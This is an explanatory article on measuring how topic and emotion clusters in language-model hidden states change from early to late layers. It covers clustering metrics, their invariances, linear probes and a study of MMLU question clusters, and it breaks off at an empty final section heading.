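# How concept and emotion clusters in language models change from early to late layers

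## What does it mean for concepts or emotions to cluster in a layer?

A language model predicts how a text continues by processing it in a fixed series of steps called layers. Each layer computes vectors, long lists of numbers that you can picture as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers say that a topic such as chemistry clusters in a layer if the points for texts about chemistry lie nearer to each other than to the points for texts about football. Similarly, an emotion such as fear clusters if the points for frightened messages lie near each other and apart from those for sad or cheerful ones. Every layer moves the points, so how well a topic or emotion clusters can change from layer to layer.

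The meaning of a statement such as "fear clusters at layer 20" depends on which of a text's many vectors the researcher took, whether each point is one text or an average over hundreds, and whether people or an algorithm drew the groups. Papers make these choices differently but often use the same word for the results. Whether a model feels anything is a separate question. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) stress that the representations they found do not imply subjective experience.

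### From a message to its hidden states

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a prompt to evoke fear without naming it, which begins "There's someone trying to break into my apartment right now". A tokeniser first cuts this sentence into about a dozen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. In most current models, the vector for "now" at this stage, layer 0, is the same in a message about a burglary as in a birthday invitation.

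The layers then revise these vectors. Nearly all the models in this field are decoder-only transformers, in which each token position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. An attention block computes a weighted mix of information from the positions up to the current one, and the model adds the result to the current position's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at that one position, and the model adds this result as well. For token position $i$ and layer $l$:

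$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention and $f$ is that of the feed-forward network. Attention lets the vector at "now" include information from "break into" and "my apartment", and therefore about danger, although the token itself is neutral.

Because layers only add to the vector at each position, that vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and likens it to a communication channel through which early layers pass information to later ones. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

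A hidden state is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A text of twelve tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore has 12 × 33 hidden states, counting layer 0. Because some models have more layers than others (Llama-3.1-8B has 32, Gemma-2-9B has 42), researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B are both at relative depth 0.5.

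### Why the last layer serves the next token

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a prediction in three operations, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) sets out in the usual form. The first is a final normalisation. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which discards the original length and keeps the direction. It then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which generally changes the direction. The second operation is the unembedding, which uses a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. Each token's score is the dot product of its column with the normalised hidden state. The third is the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

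Developers train the whole model to give a high probability to the token that actually came next, and every layer contributes to that prediction. Later layers build on a hidden state from the middle of the model at its own position, and their attention can carry parts of it to later positions. No attention block follows the last layer, so the final hidden state at "now" affects only the prediction of the token after "now".

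For the burglary message, that token might be a full stop, a comma or "and". A cheerful message that also ends in "right now" is likely to be followed by similar tokens, so the last hidden states of the two messages may lie close together despite their different moods. The burglary message's vector may still encode fear, since information persists in the residual stream until something removes it. But predicting the next token hardly requires the two messages to be far apart.

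Researchers can also use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier hidden state to show which tokens it already makes most likely. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds a trained correction for each layer before the unembedding. Both lenses measure how near a hidden state is to a prediction, not how near it is to the hidden states of similar texts.

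Researchers usually obtain hidden states through a software library. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, part of the documentation for the most common one, warns that some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. The last point on a curve across layers can therefore have gone through an operation that the earlier points have not, and this is the first thing to check if the curve jumps there.

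### Which token stands for the text

To compare whole texts, a researcher needs one vector per text at each layer, but the model produces one per token. Reducing the token vectors to one is generally called pooling. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes this step as a function that takes a table of $T$ token vectors and returns a single vector. If the researcher pools by taking the vector at one position, that position is called the readout position.

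Taking the last token makes sense in a decoder-only model because only the last position can draw on the entire text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) contrasts this with mean pooling and max pooling. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which keeps widespread signals visible but dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, which preserves such brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compares 19 pooling rules and complains that published work typically uses one without trying any others.

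*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out a weakness in the last-token rationale, which is that the vector is trained to predict a token, not to summarise a sentence. One remedy is to change the text so that predicting the next token requires summarising what came before. The PromptEOL method prompts the model to express a sentence in one word and takes the hidden state just before that word. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, do something similar for emotions. In their main prompt, they ask for the single emotion that a text expresses, give the text, and end with "Emotion:" plus any markers the model's chat format appends. They then take the hidden state at the final position.

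When the burglary message is placed in that prompt, the likely next token changes from a comma to something like "fear". Predicting it now favours separating frightened from cheerful messages, which there was little reason to do without the prompt. So two researchers can run the same sentence through the same model, both read "the last token of the last layer", and get quite different representations if only one of them uses the prompt.

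A common way to compare two texts' vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. Another is straight-line distance, often after scaling all vectors to length one, as Iyer and colleagues do. Either measure can be used to compare how close the burglary message is, at each layer, to a note about a failed exam or a new puppy.

### Clouds of texts and maps of averages

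What each point represents matters as much as how one obtains it. Iyer and colleagues represent each of 36,308 Reddit comments as one point per layer, and each comment has one emotion label. The comments labeled "fear" form a cloud, and one can ask whether it is separate from the cloud for "sadness".

Sofroniew and colleagues work with one point per emotion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, for 171 emotion words, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics per emotion. Within each story they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

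$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $E$ is the number of emotions. The result $v_e$ is an emotion vector. As a further cleaning step they removed from these vectors the directions that account for half of the variation among emotionally neutral texts. At each layer this leaves a map of 171 points, each standing for about 1,200 stories.

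The average positions of different emotions can form an orderly pattern even when the individual texts overlap heavily. Suppose the averages for fear and sadness lie 1 unit apart, and individual texts scatter along the line between them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 units. With equally many texts of each kind, the best cut-off on that line sorts only about 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. But if we average 1,200 independent texts for each emotion, the uncertainty of each average falls to 3 divided by the square root of 1,200, or about 0.09 units, so the two averages are clearly separate. Averaging cancels what differs from text to text (topic, length, names, style) and keeps what the texts of one emotion have in common.

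The two pictures answer different questions, and neither is wrong. Iyer and colleagues make a similar distinction between "concept availability" and "utterance organization". A model can hold information about fear without sorting naturally occurring comments into a distinct region for fear. A tidy map of emotion vectors is evidence about how emotion concepts relate to each other, but it is little evidence about whether a new frightened message will be represented near other frightened messages.

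### Who draws the groups

Researchers can group points by human labels or with a clustering algorithm. With labels, they measure whether points that share a label lie close together. A clustering algorithm forms groups without using the labels. The usual choice is k-means, for which the researcher fixes the number of groups, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. It returns $k$ groups from any data with enough distinct points, even if the data has no separate clusters, so getting groups from k-means doesn't show that the data is clustered.

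Iyer and colleagues use k-means in two ways. They set $k$ to the number of human labels and check how closely the groups match the labels, and they also vary $k$ from 2 to 35 to find which number of groups separates most sharply. The silhouette score compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and it can be computed for either the human groups or the k-means groups. A high score for k-means groups means that the points fall into clumps, but only by comparing the clumps with labels can we learn whether they follow emotion or something else, such as subject matter or comment length.

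### Which emotions, and how many

Psychologists describe emotions in two main ways, which suggest different geometries. One sorts emotions into categories, such as Paul Ekman's six: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. The other places them on continuous scales, mainly valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how activated). Fear and anger are separate categories but lie close together on these scales, because both are unpleasant and highly activated. Sadness is also unpleasant but has lower arousal. If a model arranged texts purely by valence and arousal, we would expect a gradient from fear to anger, with no gap between them. The categories would then separate poorly even though the texts were arranged systematically.

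The most common source of labelled texts is GoEmotions. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, collected about 58,000 English Reddit comments of 3 to 30 tokens and asked three raters, or five where the first three shared no label, which emotions the writer expressed. Raters could choose several of 27 emotions, or "neutral" if they were not certain of any. Demszky and colleagues also group these 28 labels into seven classes and into four:

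| Seven classes | The 28 labels they contain | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| joy | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief | positive |
| anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval | negative |
| disgust | disgust | negative |
| fear | fear, nervousness | negative |
| sadness | sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse | negative |
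| surprise | surprise, confusion, curiosity, realization | ambiguous |
| neutral | neutral | neutral |

Going from seven classes to four merges only the four negative families. Joy becomes "positive" and surprise becomes "ambiguous", each with the same members, and neutral stays as it is. "Ambiguous" here means that an emotion can be pleasant or unpleasant, not that raters were unsure about it. The burglary message would presumably be labelled fear at the first two levels and negative at the third. A milder worry is harder to place, because the raters' instructions defined fear as "being afraid or worried" and nervousness as "apprehension, worry, anxiety".

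The human labels used to judge the clusters are themselves imprecise. At least three raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments, and agreement was lowest for grief and nervousness. The classes are also very unequal in size. Of the single-label comments that Iyer and colleagues kept, 12,823 are neutral and 39 express grief. When a model's hidden states fail to separate nervousness from fear, the labels may be part of the reason.

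### Three questions

The first task in studying these clusters is to describe how the grouping of texts, by topic or by emotion, changes from the first layer to the last, and whether the map of emotion vectors changes in the same way.

Clustering sometimes declines near the output, and the additive structure of the residual stream allows two explanations. Later layers may have removed the information that distinguished a frightened message from a sad one. Or they may have kept that information and added something larger, such as preparation for the next token, which now dominates the distances between texts.

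The third question is which measurements can tell these cases apart. A silhouette score depends on the distances between hidden states, whereas the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those states, depends on whether a linear boundary can separate the classes. If a layer adds large variation unrelated to emotion, the score can fall sharply even though a boundary still separates the emotions.

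## How is clustering measured at each layer?

Researchers summarize the hidden states at each layer as a single number and plot it against depth. This number can change from layer to layer even if the grouping doesn't. The vectors may all grow longer by the same factor (uniform scaling), gain the same offset (shifting), turn together (rotation), or spread out along only one direction (stretching). Two groups that a straight boundary separates stay separable after any of these changes, but most measures change under at least one of them.

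### The silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score for how well a single point fits its group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the point's mean distance to the other members of its own group. To find $b$, we compute the point's mean distance to the members of each other group and keep the smallest. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a score of 0 means it is equally far from its own group and the nearest other group. A negative score means the point is closer on average to another group than to its own. A point alone in its group scores 0, a convention Rousseeuw calls arbitrary. A layer's silhouette score is the average of $s$ over all points.

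In this example, six points lie on a line, with one group at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 5, 6 and 7. The second group then moves to 3, 4 and 5. The table gives the first group's scores, and the second group's scores are the same in reverse order.

| Point | $a$ | $b$, other group at 5, 6, 7 | $s$ | $b$, other group at 3, 4, 5 | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.67 |
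| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mean | | | 0.73 | | 0.51 |

The score drops from about 0.73 to 0.51, but a single threshold still sorts all six points correctly in each layout, at 3.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The score drops because the gap is narrower, and most of the drop comes from the points next to the gap. If we wrongly assign the point at 2 in the first layout to the far group, its score changes from 0.625 to -0.625. Rousseeuw points out that with exactly two groups, moving a point to the other group always reverses the sign of its score.

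### Human labels or discovered groups

The formula needs only distances and a grouping, which can come from any source. In Rousseeuw's example, the points have no coordinates. Political science students rated how different twelve countries were from each other, and an algorithm similar to k-means divided the countries into groups. The average silhouette score was 0.28 for two groups and 0.33 for three, and no other number of groups he tried scored higher than three. Comparing scores this way helps to choose the number of groups.

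Scoring human labels can give a very different result from scoring k-means groups on the same data, but the two can also agree. For example, a layer might place two frightened messages at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two sad messages at (2, 0) and (2, 1). The first coordinate varies with emotion and the second with subject, such as home or school. The silhouette score for the emotion labels is 0.53. The best k-means split into two groups also separates the messages by emotion, so it has the same score.

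If a later layer stretches the second coordinate by a factor of four, the messages lie at (0, 0), (0, 4), (2, 0) and (2, 4). The silhouette for the emotion labels falls to -0.19, although a vertical line at 1 still separates the emotions perfectly. The best k-means split is now by subject, and its silhouette is again 0.53. A researcher who scored only the k-means groups would see the same score at both layers and could miss that the groups were now divided by subject instead of emotion.

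Iyer and colleagues found a milder version of this difference when they varied the number of k-means groups. The silhouette was highest at two groups in all seven models, and those groups largely matched positive and negative emotion, so the sharpest division in the data was much coarser than the 28 GoEmotions labels. Agreement with those labels kept rising as they added groups and reached 95% of its maximum at 13 to 17 groups.

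### What leaves the silhouette unchanged

For straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the distance between points $x$ and $y$ is $\lVert x - y \rVert$. If a layer adds the same vector $t$ to every point, the offset cancels:

$$\lVert (x + t) - (y + t) \rVert = \lVert x - y \rVert$$

Every $a$ and $b$ therefore stays the same, and so does the silhouette. If a layer instead multiplies every vector by a positive number $c$, each distance also grows by $c$. The nearest other group remains the nearest, and $c$ cancels from the score:

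$$\frac{cb - ca}{\max(ca, cb)} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Rotation preserves all distances, so it has no effect either. Stretching one direction changes some distances more than others, as with the four messages.

Adding a constant to every distance changes the score, unlike shifting the points. If we add 10 to every distance in the first layout on the line, the score of the point at 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.28. Rousseeuw therefore requires distances on a ratio scale, where a distance of 6 means twice as far apart as a distance of 3.

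Many papers use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, even if a layer lengthens some vectors more than others. Adding the same vector to all of them can change it, though, because that changes the angles between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995.

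Silhouettes computed with cosine distance are not comparable to those computed with Euclidean distance, even when all vectors have length one. Cosine distance is then half the squared Euclidean distance, and squaring increases the ratio of long distances to short ones. For the same points in the first layout on the line, squaring every distance raises the mean silhouette from 0.73 to 0.91.

### Agreement between two groupings: ARI and AMI

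Researchers usually check how well k-means clusters match the human labels. The two standard measures of this match correct for the agreement that random grouping would produce.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of texts. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two texts together or both keep them apart, and the Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which they agree. Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, subtracted the value expected by chance, $E[\mathrm{RI}]$:

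$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

The expected value is an average over random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings score 1, random groupings score 0 on average, and groupings that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

Suppose an algorithm splits three fear comments and three sadness comments into two groups, one with two of the fear comments and the other with the remaining four comments. The labels and the groups agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.67. Random groups of two and four would have an average Rand index of 0.51, and correcting for chance gives an ARI of 0.32.

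Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing a text's group reduces the uncertainty about its label. If $n_{ij}$ of the $n$ texts have label $i$ and fall in group $j$, with $n_i$ texts under that label and $m_j$ in that group, the mutual information is

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{n} \log \frac{n \, n_{ij}}{n_i \, m_j}$$

The uncertainty itself is the entropy, $H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \log \frac{n_i}{n}$ for the labels and likewise for the groups. A common version of AMI is then

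$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{\mathrm{MI} - E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\frac{1}{2}(H_{\text{labels}} + H_{\text{groups}}) - E[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

*Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) is the usual reference for the correction. Normalised mutual information (NMI) leaves out both $E[\mathrm{MI}]$ terms. For the six comments, NMI is 0.48 and AMI is 0.36. If the algorithm had put each comment in its own group, NMI would rise to 0.56, even though that grouping is useless, and AMI would fall to 0.

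Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unbalanced and some are small. GoEmotions has very unequal classes, so Iyer and colleagues use AMI to compare groups with labels. They compare AMI values only within one set of labels, because the value also depends on how many labels there are and how common each is. For example, a higher AMI for four sentiment classes than for 28 emotions would not show that sentiment is better organised.

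They instead use ARI to check whether k-means finds the same two groups from different random starting points. Across three starts, the ARI ranged from 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.99 for Gemma-2-2B. The calculation uses no human labels, so a high value means the groups are reproducible, whatever they represent.

Both indices use only the two groupings, not the coordinates of the texts. Shifting, uniform scaling and rotation don't change which k-means split is best, so they leave both indices unchanged, apart from differences due to k-means' random start. Stretching can change the split. For the four messages, the stretch lowers both AMI and ARI with the emotion labels from 1 to -0.5.

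### Distances within and between classes

The generalised discrimination value (GDV) compares average distances within classes and between them. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced it mainly for image classifiers. They first rescale every dimension separately, by subtracting its mean over all texts, dividing by its standard deviation and halving the result. With $K$ classes in $D$ dimensions, the value is

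$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \bar{d}(C_k) - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<m} \bar{d}(C_k, C_m) \right]$$

where $\bar{d}(C_k)$ is the mean distance between two members of class $k$, and $\bar{d}(C_k, C_m)$ is the mean distance between a member of class $k$ and one of class $m$. Lower values mean better separation, which is easy to forget when a GDV curve stands beside a silhouette curve. Randomly shuffled labels give about 0. Two equally large classes give -1 if each has shrunk to a single point and the two points differ in every dimension. The two layouts on the line score -0.70 and -0.49. Each class counts equally in the formula, however many texts it has, whereas the average silhouette gives large classes more weight.

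Shifting or uniformly scaling the data doesn't change the GDV, and neither does stretching it along a coordinate axis, because of the rescaling. The GDV of the four messages is -0.15 both before and after the stretch. However, the GDV depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the original four messages by 45 degrees, emotion and subject each contribute to both coordinates, and the GDV changes from -0.15 to -0.50 even though all distances between messages stay the same.

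Schilling and colleagues measured how much the GDV changes under random linear maps, which rotate and stretch the data at once. Across 10,000 artificial datasets with 2 to 10 dimensions, the GDV typically rose or fell by up to 0.1. Its average before mapping was only -0.115, so a small rise or dip in a GDV curve could come entirely from such a map.

A simpler ratio for two classes comes from Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, which tracks concepts such as credibility and negation through 35 models. It divides the distance between the two class means by the spread within the classes:

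$$S = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}(\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr} \Sigma_B)}}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_A$ is the sum of class A's variances over all dimensions, so the denominator is roughly how far a text typically is from its class mean. With sample variances, the two layouts on the line give 5 and 3. Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the data doesn't change $S$, but stretching the four messages lowers it from 2.83 to 0.71.

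As Henry explains, $S$ differs from Fisher's criterion, the classical measure of linear separability, which counts only the spread along the direction that separates the classes. The difference is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, if two classes have means 2 units apart and their texts scatter independently in all 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, a threshold along the line between the means sorts about 98% of the texts correctly. But $S$ is only 0.06, because its denominator also includes the spread in the 4,095 dimensions where the classes don't differ.

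Mahalanobis distance would correct for this by rescaling the space according to the full covariance within the classes. Henry avoids it because it requires inverting a large covariance matrix, and the estimate is unreliable in so many dimensions without further constraints. The measure Henry uses instead is quick to compute and needs no training, but it doesn't necessarily rise and fall with linear separability.

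### Nearest neighbours and pairwise distances

Neighbour measures show how often an item's nearest neighbours belong to the same group, even when the group isn't round or compact. For example, a long, curved band of messages expressing fear can have a poor silhouette score even if every message's closest neighbours also express fear. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) computed the share of each image's $k$ nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class, at each layer of several vision networks. It included this measure in case the number of groups set for k-means did not match the actual clusters.

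The share is not corrected for chance. For one of their networks, a Vision Transformer, it was 0.20 on 15 classes seen in fine-tuning and 0.36 on five unseen classes. The other two measures were higher for the seen classes, with NMI at 0.84 against 0.26 and linear-probe accuracy at 0.96 against 0.90. Part of the reason may be that guessing would give a share of about 0.07 with 15 equal classes and 0.20 with five. Within a single set of classes, the three measures mostly agreed, and in most cases they gave the same best layer.

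A related measure compares two layers without using labels. Let $N_l(i)$ be the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $i$ at layer $l$. The neighbour overlap of layers $l$ and $m$, averaged over $n$ texts, is

$$O_{lm} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{|N_l(i) \cap N_m(i)|}{k}$$

An overlap of 1 means that every text keeps the same neighbours, and random neighbours would give about $k/(n-1)$. Both neighbour measures depend only on which distances are shortest, so if the distance is Euclidean, shifting, rotation and uniform scaling do not change them, but stretching can. With $k = 1$, each of the four messages has its same-emotion partner as its nearest neighbour before the stretch and its same-subject partner afterwards, so the same-label share falls from 1 to 0 and the overlap between the two layers is 0.

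Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the distances, not just the shortest. For each layer, the researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of items, then correlates the two tables, counting each pair once:

$$\mathrm{RSA}_{lm} = \operatorname{corr}\left(d_{ij}^{(l)},\, d_{ij}^{(m)}\right)_{i<j}$$

A rank correlation is common because it depends only on whether pairs that are far apart in one layer are also relatively far apart in the other. RSA suits maps of averages such as the 171 emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, for which each table has 14,535 distinct pairs. A high correlation means the map has a similar arrangement in both layers, even if that arrangement has nothing to do with valence or any other human category.

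With Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by shifting, rotation and uniform scaling, since a correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. With cosine distances, shifting can change the result. Stretching changes it with either distance. For the four messages, the rank correlation between the original and the stretched layer is 0.5. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another widely used way to compare layers, responds similarly to these changes. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) attribute CKA's popularity partly to its robustness to rotation and uniform scaling.

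### Linear-probe accuracy

A linear probe computes one score per label from a hidden state $h$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The researcher fits the probe's weights $W$ and offsets $b$ on some of the texts, leaves the language model unchanged, and measures the share of other texts that the probe labels correctly. Testing on other texts is essential because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can usually fit any labels, even random ones, perfectly for a few hundred texts.

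Probe accuracy is the least sensitive of these measures to the shape of the cloud. If a layer transforms every hidden state $h$ to $Ah + t$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, a probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ and offsets $b - WA^{-1}t$ gives exactly the same scores as the original probe with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, so the same boundaries are still available. This holds for any combination of shifting, rotation, uniform scaling and stretching. A vertical line sorts the four messages perfectly in both layers.

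The invariance is only approximate, because most researchers penalise large weights to avoid overfitting. Multiplying all hidden states by $c$ lets the probe use weights smaller by the same factor, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $c^2$. Researchers can correct for this by choosing a new penalty for each layer, as Iyer and colleagues do on separate validation texts. But stretching a single direction reduces the penalty for relying on that direction relative to the others, and no single penalty setting can correct for that.

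Accuracy is also misleading when some labels are much more common than others. In Iyer and colleagues' dataset, a probe that labeled every comment neutral would be right 35% of the time. They therefore report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct) and recall (the share of the label's texts that the probe finds). The always-neutral probe would have a macro F1 of about 0.02.

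### The invariances side by side

The table shows what happens to each measure when a layer changes the hidden states in one of the four ways. Distances are Euclidean, and the hidden states are not normalised first. The last column gives the values for the four messages before and after the stretch.

| Measure | Shifting | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Stretching one direction | Four messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
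| Silhouette, emotion labels | same | same | same | changes | 0.53 → -0.19 |
| AMI or ARI, k-means against labels | same | same | same | can change | 1 → -0.5 |
| GDV | same | same | changes | same along a coordinate axis | -0.15 → -0.15 |
| Class-mean distance over spread | same | same | same | changes | 2.83 → 0.71 |
| Same-label share of nearest neighbours | same | same | same | can change | 1 → 0 |
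| Neighbour overlap between layers | same | same | same | can change | 0 between the two |
| RSA between layers | same | same | same | changes | 0.5 between the two |
| Linear probe without a penalty | same | same | same | same | 100% → 100% |

The first column changes if each vector is scaled to length one before measuring, as Iyer and colleagues do for clustering. An offset shared by all texts changes the directions of the vectors, so it also changes the Euclidean distances between them after scaling.

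## How does the separation of topics and concepts change with depth?

No single layer separates all topics and concepts best. Exam questions preceded by solved examples group by subject most clearly in the first sixth of a model's layers. Grammatical constructions form their clearest clusters about a third of the way through BERT, and hidden states from around the middle of a model often work best in general text-comparison tasks. A linear classifier that tells fields of science apart keeps getting more accurate up to the final layers. Much of this variation arises because researchers measured different things, and some may arise because only some categories help to predict the next token.

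### From subjects to answers

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied how six models represent exam questions at each layer. The models came from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study compared two ways of adapting a model to such questions. Few-shot prompting puts solved example questions, or shots, before the new one and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here on 1,065 or 1,439 questions. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects and four answer options per question. For 9,181 of them, at most 200 per subject, Doimo and colleagues analysed each layer's vector for the prompt's last token, where the model predicts a letter from A to D.

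They used density-peak clustering instead of k-means. It treats each crowded region of the space as a cluster, so clusters can have any shape and the researcher doesn't set their number in advance. The method first estimates the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius by $2^{1/d}$. That factor is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in sixteen. For each point, the method divides the distance to the 32nd nearest neighbour by the distance to the 16th, then finds the $d$ that best fits these ratios.

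It then estimates the density around each point:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i}$$

Here $k$ is 16, $N$ is the number of points, and $V_i$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball around point $i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. In 16 dimensions, a ball with a radius only 10% smaller gives a density more than five times as high.

A point that is denser than all its neighbours is a candidate peak. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour, so following these links from any point leads to a peak. Where two clusters meet, the method compares each peak with the densest point on their border. If a peak is not significantly denser than that border point, chance variation in the sample could have produced the dip between them, and the method merges the two clusters. The remaining borders show which clusters are related, since similar clusters have denser borders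 between them.

With five examples in the prompt, the clusters in early layers matched the subjects closely. The ARI peaked at 0.82 in Llama-3-8B (layer 4 of 32), 0.72 in Llama-3-70B (layer 7 of 80) and 0.63 in Mistral-7B (layer 5 of 32), at relative depths of 0.09 to 0.16. Without examples, it stayed below 0.27. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, in 75 of the 77 clusters, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. High passes joined related subjects into larger groups, such as medicine with biology, and philosophy with jurisprudence and moral disputes.

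The result with five examples may overstate how well the models group questions by subject. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from a part of MMLU that contains exactly five per subject. If each question's examples come from its own subject, as is usual with MMLU, then all the astronomy prompts contain the same five solved questions and differ only in the order of the examples and the final question. Their hidden states could cluster because the prompts share most of their text. Testing prompts with examples from other subjects would show how much the shared text matters. Prompts without examples don't have this problem. With those prompts, the match between clusters and subjects in Llama-3-8B was weak but stayed near its maximum until about layer 13.

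### What happens in the middle of the network

Several measurements of Llama-3-8B change around layer 16 or 17. The intrinsic dimension rises from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16, then drops sharply over the next three layers. With examples in the prompt, the number of clusters falls from 60 or 70 to between 10 and 20. The share of questions that lie well inside a cluster, where Doimo and colleagues consider the assignment reliable, also falls. The other models show the same two phases, although the intrinsic dimension has no peak in Llama-2-7B, the least accurate of them. The density estimates are least reliable near the transition. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, but the intrinsic dimension of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reaches 21.

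The match between clusters and subjects weakens in the second half of the network, but the subjects may not have become mixed, because ARI also falls when clusters merge whole subjects. With 57 equally large subjects, ARI would be only about 0.28 for ten equal clusters of whole subjects and about 0.51 for twenty. A layer that kept all of biology apart from all of physics, but no longer separated the subjects within them, would therefore have a low ARI.

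In the fine-tuned models, the clusters after the transition group questions by answer letter. Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters contain more than 70% of the questions, and the most common letter in these clusters accounts for over 90% of their questions. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and answers reaches about 0.25, compared to less than 0.05 with few-shot prompts. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers most. Neighbour overlap between the fine-tuned and original models falls from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

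These two versions of Llama-3-8B are almost equally accurate, with 65.1% correct after five examples and 64.8% after fine-tuning. The unembedding picks a letter by computing one linear score for each, so a linear readout of the last hidden state works about equally well in both, but only the fine-tuned version has clear clusters by answer. Doimo and colleagues explain that points can lie on the correct side of a decision boundary but too close to it for the density to have separate peaks. The peaks sharpen as a model becomes more confident and the points move away from the boundary. In Llama-3-70B, which is more accurate, few-shot prompts also produced clusters by answer, with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40, close to the 0.45 after fine-tuning.

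Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama-3-8B with about 6,700 questions from other sources, mostly on science and engineering. The intrinsic dimension again peaked at layer 15 or 16, and with few-shot prompts the ARI between clusters and subjects exceeded 0.8 before layer 17. After that layer, the fine-tuned model's clusters again matched the answers best, but with an ARI of only about 0.15.

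### Concepts with several peaks

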